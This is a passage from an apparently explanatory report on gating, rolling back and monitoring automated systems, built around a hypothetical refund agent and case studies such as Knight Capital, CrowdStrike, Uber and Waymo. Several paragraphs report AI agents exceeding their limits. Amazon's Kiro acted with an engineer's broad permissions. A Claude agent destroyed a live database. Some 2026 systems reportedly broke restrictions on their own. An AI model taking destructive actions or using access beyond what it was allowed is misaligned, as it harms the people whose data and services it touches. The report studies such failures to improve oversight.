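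It is better to raise the share of traffic and the payment limit at different times. If the retailer raises the share from 1% to 10% and the limit from $50 to $500 in the same week, and mistakes double, it won't know which change was responsible. Each increase should also expire unless someone renews it, as with the mileage caps that Waymo's Safety Board sets.

If something goes wrong, engineers can reinstall the previous version within minutes, called a rollback. This stops new mistakes but doesn't bring the money back. A customer who received $400 by mistake may have spent it, and one whom the agent wrongly refused may have moved to another shop. AWS's design records the state before each action so that operators can recover from a wrong one. This works well for an address the agent changed in the retailer's own database, but the retailer doesn't control a customer's bank account. When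 the Citigroup trader cancelled the basket, $1.4 billion of shares had already changed hands.

A rollback plan should therefore also cover repairing the decisions the agent has already made. The gate's log should show which version made each decision, so that staff can find every customer affected, apologise to those it refused and decide which overpayments to ask for. The retailer should estimate the cost of these repairs before it expands the agent's use. It shouldn't let the agent make 500 wrong decisions in a week if staff couldn't repair that many in the same time.

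### Tesla in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, an employee who could stop it. It began removing the monitors from some cars in January 2026. Progress was slow, but by 20 August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be driving without them, Bonk (2026) reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

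A safety monitor hides evidence of a system's failures, as a payment limit does. If the monitor stops the car before it hits a cyclist, the failure doesn't appear in the crash statistics. To decide whether the monitors could leave, Tesla needed to know how often they had stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't, which can't be inferred from a low crash rate with monitors on board.

Tesla's best-known safety figure has the same problem. The company advertises that cars using its Full Self-Driving software have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, a claim that *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports but disputes. Drivers must supervise the software in customers' cars, so at best the figure describes the software and the driver together and can't justify removing the driver.

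Companies must report crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In July, Walford (2026) wrote in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had filed four new reports, one classed as a collision involving a remote operator. Motorhead, a pseudonymous blogger and critic of Tesla, writes that robotaxi crashes in the latest federal data have risen faster than the miles driven, and counts five interventions by remote operators. Tesla's safety case has to cover both the software mistakes that remote operators can hide, as monitors do, and the mistakes that remote operators can make themselves.

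Motorhead also counts crashes in which airbags deployed while Tesla's driver-assistance software was in use. From January to September 2026 there were 414 off the highway, up 186% on the year before, and 536 on highways, up 160%. Motorhead says that miles grew more slowly than crashes, which would mean the crash rate rose. The shift toward city driving, which is harder and rose from 36% to 42% of miles, can't explain the increase on highways. These crashes happened in supervised cars, so they are only indirect evidence about the robotaxis.

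This evidence is a reason for concern, but it doesn't settle whether the Austin cars are more dangerous than human drivers. That comparison would require the number of miles driven without monitors, the crashes over those miles and every intervention by a remote operator. By the 3/n rule, about 800,000 miles without a crash would show that the cars crash no more often than people do, using the higher of Kalra and Paddock's two crash rates for human drivers.

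In early September, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*, reports that NHTSA said a day later that it was in contact with the company and evaluating the rollout. The missing wheel makes demotion to an earlier stage harder. Tesla could put a human monitor with a stop button back in the car, but that person couldn't take over the driving. A company that removes the controls an earlier stage requires should have stronger evidence than one that can still go back.

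### Anthropic's staged release

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking ability than earlier ones, only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model was substantially better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

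This order makes sense when the harm is irreversible. If a criminal uses a model to steal a hospital's records, withdrawing the model won't get them back, so it helps if defenders have had the model first. Sending suspicious requests to a weaker model also makes false blocks less harmful, because a student with an innocent question about network security gets a less capable answer instead of none.

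But the selected organisations had little reason to attack anyone, so two months with them could show how well the model finds flaws and very little about how criminals would use it. Anthropic could only begin to learn that after the general release. The requests that its safeguards divert correspond to the retailer's refused payments. An absence of successful attacks would mean little without a count of those requests.

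## How gates are bypassed

A retailer's refund agent is prompted to follow the company's refund policy, which is a shared document. Someone in customer service adds a sentence saying that regular customers need not send photographs of damaged goods, and within minutes the agent is paying them without evidence. Every change to the prompt has to pass the full test, but nobody thought to include changes to the policy, so an untested agent is now paying out money even though nobody broke a rule.

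Changes get past a gate by a handful of common routes, and one accident often involves several.

| Route | How it could happen to the refund agent | Sign it leaves | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A path the gate doesn't cover | Someone edits the policy document that the agent reads | The agent's decisions shift, but the log shows no promotion | List everything that can change a decision, and put all of it behind the gate |
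| A check switched off or left alert-only | An engineer turns off the duplicate check because it blocks honest refunds | The check never triggers, or it sends alerts while payments go through | The agent can't pay while the check is off, and only someone outside the team can turn it off |
| An emergency exception that becomes permanent | A manager raises the payment limit for the Christmas rush, and it is still high in March | The exception is older than the emergency | The exception expires automatically |
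| A threshold lowered after the results | A manager decides that a wrong payment of $540 isn't serious after all | The new limit has a later date than the test | A new limit applies only to a new test |
| A change relabelled as minor | The team installs a new model as "supplier maintenance" | More and more changes carry the label | Someone other than the proposer assigns the label, based on what the change could do |
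| Live credentials in a test system | A tester copies the live payment key into the sandbox to fix a broken connection | The live payment log shows requests from a test machine | The live service refuses every request from test machines |

### Knight Capital: one server in eight

In 2012, Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight added code for it to the software it used to send orders to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

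The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and relied on a counter to stop once the customer had all the shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

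From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Installing in stages probably gave little protection, because the programme the code was written for hadn't started and the servers had none of its orders to handle.

On 1 August, seven of Knight's servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. That server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

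The new code worked, but the installation missed a server, so more thorough testing of the code wouldn't have prevented this. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have found the missed server. A script could also compare the software on every server with the approved version and block the connection to the market if any differed. The retailer needs a similar check on the refund agent's model, prompt, tools and policy document.

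Knight had a warning that morning. Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight's unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit couldn't block orders because Knight hadn't connected it to the software that sent them. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, and didn't display the limits or send automatic alerts. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so a $2 million limit that blocked orders could have stopped the trading almost immediately.

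Knight's rollback made the problem worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Going back to an earlier version is safe only if that version can handle current inputs. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped the losses while staff looked for the cause.

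Knight had earlier reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the SEC's market access rule. But the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which is a poor way to find a missing one. The retailer could instead pick a refund and list every person, file and program that could have changed the amount, and that list would have included the policy document.

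Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

### CrowdStrike: an update that did not count as software

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) compares the two ways the company then updated its security software, which runs deep inside Windows on customers' computers. New versions of the program went through automated and manual tests, then to the company's staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. Updates describing new kinds of attack went out much faster. An automatic validator checked them, but they were not released in stages.

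At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these content updates, which crashed Windows. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). Withdrawing it didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. The number of computers running the software didn't return to roughly 99% of its earlier level until about 29 July.

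CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a detection feature released that February. The feature's definition specified 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. The tests didn't reveal this because their setting for the 21st value matched anything, so the program never read that value. One of the July updates required a specific match for the 21st value, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist and crashed, which also crashed Windows. The validator let the update through because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

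CrowdStrike had relied on a successful stress test in March, its trust in the validator, and four earlier updates that had caused no trouble. By the zero-failure rule, four successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. None of the four updates had used the 21st value, so they provided no evidence about it.

CrowdStrike describes this kind of content as "configuration data", not code. The description is accurate but a poor reason for a weaker gate, because a file that millions of computers read can do as much damage as a new program. For the refund agent, one sentence in a policy document may change more payments than a new model would.

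The best argument for the fast route is that attackers don't wait for a staged release, but the stages can be short. This update crashed computers soon after they received it, so waiting an hour after a small first release would probably have revealed the fault. If one in 1,000 of the affected computers had received it first, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now sends content updates to a small group first and then to successively larger ones, waiting at each step. Customers can choose when and where to install them. The company also added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of its list.

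"Minor" is as hard to define in advance as "material" was in California's proposed rule. The retailer could call a change minor only if it can't affect who gets paid, how much they get or what evidence they need. It could also look for mislabeled changes by replaying 300 recorded requests through the old and new versions and comparing the decisions. A language model may decide the same case differently on two runs, so the retailer would first have to run the requests through the old version twice to see how many decisions change by chance. Even if the new version changed none of the 300 decisions, it could still be altering as many as 1% of decisions overall, so the test can't prove that a change is minor.

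### Uber in Tempe: safeguards removed one at a time

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, a modified Volvo, was driving itself when it killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

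The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour.

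Three safeguards might still have helped, but Uber had weakened or removed each of them for a practical reason.

| Safeguard | At the time of the crash | Uber's reason | When testing resumed in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's automatic emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's software drove | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes couldn't rank conflicting commands | On, after Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities |
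| Hard braking by Uber's software | Suppressed for one second, then unavailable if it could no longer prevent the crash | False alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing | Available at once, even if it could only make a crash less severe |
| A second operator in the car | Removed in autumn 2017 | A tablet had simplified note-taking, and the company could run more cars | Restored |

The car had only one operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

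Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done somewhat worse. But a driver using Volvo's standard equipment would have had a backup that Uber's operator lacked.

Uber's engineers had a real technical problem with the two braking systems. They solved it within nine months of the crash, so they could presumably have solved it before sending the cars out with one operator. The NTSB criticized Uber for turning off Volvo's system without fully replacing what it did. Anyone who wants to switch off a safeguard should first have to identify a replacement and test it.

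Uber described the move to one operator as an operational decision. It also affected the safety of the test, so it should have gone through a gate, as new software would. Reviewers should also assess such changes together, because each might look tolerable to someone who assumes that the other safeguards are still there. If three independent safeguards each miss one danger in ten, all three will miss one danger in 1,000. Removing one safeguard raises this to one in 100, and removing another raises it to one in ten.

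A disabled safeguard can be hard to notice because it produces no alarms. The module that normally recorded what Volvo's safety systems did had no data on them from the Tempe trip. In a routine report, that would look much like a trip where nothing had gone wrong. A regular test of the safeguard, like the retailer's weekly $501 test payment, would reveal the difference.

### Moving the limit after the test

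An agent exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing the refund agent's zero-failure test. If managers would excuse any single serious error afterwards as an unusual case, that chance rises to 20%. If they would excuse two, it rises to 42%. The written rule still allows no serious errors, so the approval looks as strict as before. Repeated attempts at a test have a similar effect, but they at least leave a count of the failures.

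Sometimes the old limit was wrong. In the shadow run, reviewers found two wrong payments that the staff had also made without anyone noticing. The staff's known rate of 1 in 2,000 would mean three serious errors in 6,000 requests. If the two unnoticed errors are added to those, the staff's true rate would be about 1 in 1,200. That would be a reasonable argument for a looser limit, although the agent, at 1 in 750, would still fail.

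If the retailer accepts the argument, it should write down the new limit and apply it to a fresh sample. The delay also shows whether people believe in the new limit or only want this agent approved. Someone who thinks 1 in 1,200 is the right standard should be willing to keep it for the next agent.

### Live permissions without the planned review

In December 2025, an incident involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, interrupted a service that helps cloud customers track their spending. The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. The engineer involved did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required, according to a Hacker News repost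 of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

Amazon disputes the newspaper's account. In a February 2026 statement, it blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected its cloud business. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

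Both accounts describe a bypass, because an agent that inherits an engineer's permissions can do whatever the engineer can, whether or not anyone has tested the agent for that work. The retailer should give its agent a separate account with only the permissions it needs, and shouldn't let a tester lend it a manager's login. Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems, but The Stack points out that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer.

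Other agents have done more damage with live access. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and backups recovered only part of the data. As in the Replit case, the agent could reach live records during work that didn't require them. A capable system may also violate a restriction on its own initiative, as some did in the evaluation incidents of 2026, so the retailer can't rely on the agent to leave a live key unused.

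Test material can also end up in a live system. In October 2011, ten months before its larger loss, Knight used test data in a weekend recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using the data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but didn't look broadly for similar weaknesses. A system that accepts live orders should reject test data.

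### Deadlines and emergency exceptions

Deadlines and competition make all of these routes more tempting because checks take time, although the evidence from these cases is circumstantial. US regulators approved the New York Stock Exchange's programme on 3 July 2012, 29 days before it began. The SEC doesn't say that Knight rushed, and the firm may have started work earlier. Uber has said that using one operator let it test more cars. According to Ubergizmo (2026), Amazon had an internal goal of 80% weekly use of AI tools, which developers viewed with scepticism after the Kiro report.

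Good gates also get little credit. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* calls gradual release of settings "invisible labor" because nobody sees the outages it prevents. The article argues that this work makes little sense for smaller companies because it slows down their products. That is reasonable for low-risk changes, such as a button's colour, but an agent that issues refunds can still empty a small company's bank account.

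People who bypass a gate sometimes have a fair complaint. The zero-failure test rejects many good agents, and it takes 18 days even with all of the retailer's traffic. People are also more likely to bypass a gate that has no approved route for emergencies.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had one system for releasing changes gradually and another that was faster. On 5 December 2025, it was hurrying to protect customers from a critical weakness in React, a tool for building websites. According to Cloudflare, engineers released the main change gradually. They then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it and switched the tool off. This second change seemed harmless, and they made it through the faster system, which had no gradual release. It set off an outage that disrupted more than a quarter of the company's web traffic, according to Cyber Daily's *Cloudflare’s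 own goal briefly disrupts more than a quarter of its web* (2025).

A data file had caused another Cloudflare outage 17 days earlier. The company has since built a system called Snapstone, which by default applies gradual release, live monitoring and automatic rollback to configuration changes. Teams can also use it for data files and for switches like the one involved in December. They can then release an emergency change quickly without it reaching every customer at once.

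Suppose fraudsters discover that the refund agent accepts a certain forged receipt, and they take four $500 refunds a day, the most its daily limit allows. If the retailer waits 18 days to test a corrected prompt, it could lose $36,000. The retailer should first send all claims with such receipts to staff. This change reduces the agent's authority, so it doesn't need to pass a promotion gate. But if it is the week after Christmas and staff can't handle all the claims, the retailer may need to use the corrected prompt before the full test is finished.

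The emergency route should be narrow. It could allow a new prompt for claims with courier receipts, but not a higher payment limit or a change to the blocking risk gate. The finance director, or a named deputy when the director is away, would have to approve the new prompt. The builders would still have to replay some recorded claims and try the prompt on a few live ones first. These checks might take an hour and could catch a prompt that refuses every honest customer.

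The approval should expire automatically, perhaps after 72 hours. An exception with no end date can easily last for months, because removing it takes work and might break something, while leaving it in place seems harmless. When the approval expires, staff should handle the claims, since restoring the old prompt would let the fraudsters back in. If the emergency continues, a different person should have to approve an extension, and the full test should already be under way.

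Within a week, someone who wasn't involved should review the payments made under the exception and ask whether the situation was really an emergency. The retailer should also count how often it uses the emergency route. If it uses it twice a month, the ordinary gate is probably too slow, or people are calling too many things emergencies. Automatic expiry discourages the team from using the emergency route routinely, because it still has to pass the full test to keep its change.

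## How gates weaken over time and how to keep them working

A year after launch, the refund agent decides nearly all of the 9,600 claims of $500 or less that the retailer receives each month. Every change has taken the approved route, every exception has expired on time, and staff check a sample of payments. Even so, the finance director's approval may be much less reliable now than when it was signed, because the agent, the customers and the staff who check payments have all changed.

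### Approvals that go out of date

Small changes to the agent add up. Suppose the retailer makes ten minor changes in the year, and none alters any of the 300 recorded decisions in the comparison test. Each could still alter up to 1% of decisions overall, so together they could alter nearly 10%. The retailer can catch this by comparing every version with the last one that passed the full test, instead of with the version just before it. A total change of 10% would almost certainly show up among 300 requests.

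The world changes too. Forged receipts become more convincing, or the courier redesigns its receipts and the agent starts rejecting genuine ones. The UK AI Security Institute's old judgement about internet access similarly went out of date as models improved.

A threshold can stop limiting what it was meant to limit even if the number stays the same. If business grows from 10,000 to 40,000 requests a month, a limit of 1 in 2,000 allows 20 serious errors a month instead of five. A worse problem is that the agent's $500 payment cap rules out serious errors, so the agent can never exceed the limit the retailer thought hardest about. A fraudster who claims $450 on each of 20 orders takes $9,000 without causing a serious error. The retailer needs to redefine a serious error, for example as more than $500 in wrong payments to one customer within a month, and test the agent against the new definition.

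### Breaches that come to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle accident that killed seven astronauts in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design didn't allow for any damage. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle came home safely. They came to expect damage that would once have alarmed them. Vaughan found that people at NASA had largely followed the rules.

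Suppose the blocking risk gate stops two of the refund agent's payments a month because of misplaced decimal points. In the first month, an engineer spends a day looking for the cause. By the tenth, the fault seems harmless and staff close the report as a "known issue". By the zero-failure rule, twenty refused payments with no losses are still consistent with harm in as many as 14% of cases, so they don't prove that the fault is harmless. They also show only that the gate catches the fault when a payment exceeds its limits. The same fault could turn a $30 partial refund on a $300 coat into a full refund, which the gate would let through.

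Besides counting every refused payment, the retailer can show the latest breach to someone who hasn't seen the earlier ones.

### Reviewers who stop looking

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments and found that people monitor an automatic system less well when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. Someone who checks refunds between phone calls, and finds more than 98 in 100 correct, works in these conditions.

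Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user's permission before acting. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they look harder at a whole plan than at one more command.

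Anthropic also measured whether people notice dangerous commands. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

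The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, so the 13.6% catch rate may be lower than in ordinary use. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, since it was making the automatic check its default. But even people who caught several times as many dangerous commands would miss many. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

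### Earned trust or habit?

Rising approval may also mean that an agent has earned it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience used it in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for when they need to step in.

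This is reasonable, since someone who has watched an agent through 750 sessions has real evidence about it. But the interruption rate is a weak measure of attention. People who approve each step can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt. The rate would tend to rise when they switch to automatic approval, even if they watched less carefully. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with danger, such as the 17% in which Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

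In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects, with 11,429 reviews in total. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

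Approval rose more with each reviewer's own experience than with the date, which counts against the explanation that the agents improved during those seven months. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is that reviewers approved out of habit as their workload grew, though they had no measure of the code's quality. The fall in comments is also weaker evidence of habit than it seems, because code that deserves approval needs fewer comments.

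Approval rates rise under both explanations, so the retailer has to measure something else.

| Measure | If the agent has earned trust | If reviewers have stopped looking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that reviewers approve | Rises | Rises |
| Mistakes that a second, independent check finds among approved decisions | Fall | Stay the same or rise |
| Time that reviewers spend on risky claims | Stays the same | Falls |
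| Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch | Stays the same | Falls |

### A check with planted errors

To plant an error, the retailer takes a real request, replaces the agent's decision with a wrong one and puts it in the reviewers' queue. Reviewers should know that the retailer does this, but not which cases it has changed. If they approve a changed case, the payment command must go to a stand-in, so that nobody receives the money.

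Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of about 70%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 81%. If they correct 1.0% of the agent's real decisions, the true rate of mistakes is about 1.0% divided by 0.70, or 1.4%. Uncertainty in the catch rate gives a range of 1.2% to 1.8%, and sampling error in the 1.0% would widen it further.

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers may have caught 24 of 25 misplaced decimal points but only 11 of 25 forged receipts. If the agent's real mistakes are mostly forgeries, the better divisor is 0.44, and the true rate is about 2.3%. The best errors to plant are therefore past mistakes that were discovered late, with the names and amounts changed.

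If the catch rate halved to 35% while the agent stayed the same, the recorded correction rate would fall from 1.0% to 0.5%, which would count toward promotion under the Digital Apprentice rule.

Inattention also delays the discovery of real changes. Suppose reviewers check 300 random decisions a month from an agent that gets 1.5% of its decisions wrong, and they investigate if they find nine or more mistakes. If they catch every mistake, the chance of an unnecessary investigation is about 4% each month. If the agent's mistake rate doubles, the chance of an investigation is 55% in the first month and 91% within three months. If the reviewers catch only 70% of mistakes after the rate doubles, the chance in the first month falls to 18%.

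Planting too many errors can distort the result, because reviewers who keep finding mistakes may become unusually alert. Fifty planted errors among 1,000 real decisions would be several times the normal rate, so the retailer should spread them over a few months. But 50 are too few to reveal a moderate decline in the catch rate. If reviewers caught 25 of the next 50, the interval would run from 37% to 63% and overlap with the previous one. Distinguishing a catch rate of 70% from one of 60% would take a few hundred planted errors.

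Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing anyone with a long run of approvals. Rotation is easy, but a run has to be very long to be good evidence of careless reviewing. A reviewer who rightly corrects 1% of decisions has a 37% chance of approving the next 100 in a row, and still a 5% chance of approving the next 300.

### When to test again

Before making any changes, the retailer should write down which ones would invalidate which test results, because a team that has just installed a new model will rarely volunteer for another full test.

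| Change | What no longer counts | What the retailer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | All results on the agent's decisions | The full test |
| A new prompt or policy affects who gets paid, how much or on what evidence | All results on the agent's decisions | The full test |
| The agent gets a new tool or permission | Checks of the sealed environment and the blocking risk gate, and results for claims where the agent might use it | Those checks, then a fresh sample of such claims |
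| The retailer starts to sell a new kind of product | Any assumption that old results apply to it | A test on claims about that product, which staff decide in the meantime |
| The payment limit rises | Any assumption that results for smaller claims apply to larger ones | A shadow run on the larger claims |
| The number of requests grows greatly | The threshold | The calculation of how many errors the retailer can accept |

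A supplier's description of an update as minor is a poor reason to skip a test. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites research on software libraries in which about a third of releases broke something that depended on them, despite version labels meant to warn of this. Evidence from one part of a system also shouldn't count as evidence for another. In their survey of service operations, Zhao and colleagues don't count live use of a data collector as live evidence for a diagnosis that researchers tested only offline.

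Some changes go unnoticed, so every approval also needs an expiry date. If there is a 3% chance each month that an unnoticed change makes the results obsolete, the results have an 83% chance of still being valid after six months and a 69% chance after a year. For an agent that pays out money, six months seems reasonable. If nobody has renewed the approval by then, the agent's daily limit should drop automatically, because people can ignore a reminder for months.

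Shadow comparison should continue after promotion, with the roles reversed. Staff could decide 200 random claims a month without seeing what the agent did, which would keep the baseline up to date and the staff in practice. Disagreements are more common than mistakes, so they reveal a change sooner. If the agent and staff normally disagree on 5% of claims, an alarm set at 16 disagreements has about a 4% chance of sounding in a month when nothing has changed. If the disagreement rate doubles to 10%, the alarm has an 86% chance of sounding in the first month. It signals when the retailer should investigate, but not whether the agent or the staff are right.

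### Upgrades and rollbacks

Qin and colleagues tested a gate for repeated upgrades on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They wrote harmless upgrades for each skill, as well as upgrades with deliberate faults, such as wider permissions or more erratic behaviour. In one arrangement, each upgrade replaced the old version immediately. In the other, it first had to pass four checks:

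- **Interface:** can the rest of the system still use it?
- **Policy:** do the existing safety rules still cover everything it may do?
- **Behaviour:** has it become more erratic, even if it succeeds more often?
- **Recovery:** can the system still stop it, or return to the old version, if it fails?

Upgrades that passed went through isolated tests and a shadow run, and the system went on monitoring them after activation.

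In the last of six rounds, immediate replacement led to unsafe activations in 60% of cases, while the gated system had none in 15 runs. Zero in 15 is still consistent with a rate as high as 18%. The arm completed 72.9% of its tasks with immediate replacement, 67.4% with the gate and 65.5% with no upgrades. By these figures, the gate kept 1.9 of the 7.4 percentage points gained by upgrading, or about a quarter, although the paper states that it kept most of the benefit. The results varied a good deal between runs, so the true share could be quite different.

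The four checks blocked none of the 18 harmless upgrades and 18 of the 24 faulty ones, leaving the other six to later stages. Of the problems that the isolated tests and shadow runs found, 40% appeared only in shadow mode. The isolated tests missed every case in which an upgrade began to retry its actions erratically, because the behavior depended on realistic timing. All of this took place in simulation, with faults that the researchers built themselves, so the percentages may not carry over to real robots or to refunds.

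For the retailer, the most useful result is that when conditions changed after an upgrade had gone live, returning to the old version restored a safe, working system only about 80% of the time. One of the paper's examples shows how an upgrade can undermine rollback. A new grasping skill succeeds more often, but uses 40% more force and skips an alignment check that the rollback procedure relied on. No single action breaks a rule, because the force stays below the safety limit and the check was optional. The team calculated from recorded runs that only 58% of rollbacks would succeed without the recovery check before activation.

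A new version of the refund agent might similarly store its case notes in a format that the old version can't read, so the retailer should practise the rollback before each launch, with cases half finished. A gentler option, which Qin and colleagues call soft demotion, is to return the new version to shadow mode for further study while the old one resumes work. This suits a version that has started to disagree with staff more often, but one that has paid the same customer twice should lose access immediately.

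### Demotion in practice: Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023, a collision involving a driverless car from Cruise, owned by General Motors, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's permits for public service and for testing without a driver. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, so it returned to an earlier stage. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension and required Cruise to meet the department's conditions before it could return. A later California State Assembly paper still describes both permits as lost.

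The department had tried a milder demotion first. After an incident with a fire truck, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs. The smaller fleet reduced the number of possible accidents but did not change how each car drove.

The grounds for the suspension included both unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision. A regulator that depends on the operator's account can't demote a system promptly if that account is incomplete. The retailer has the same weakness if its demotion rule relies on a monthly summary written by the team that built the agent. The rule should instead use the blocking risk gate's log, which the team can't edit.

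In 2026, the department imposed a narrower demotion on Waymo. Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The restriction applies to both service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026) and remains until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

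Removing freeways from the operating domain dealt with the dangerous part of the service and left the rest running. Although the order covered only California, Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). This was sensible, since a fault in understanding road closures is unlikely to be limited to California. Later in November, Waymo issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and hand-directed traffic (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

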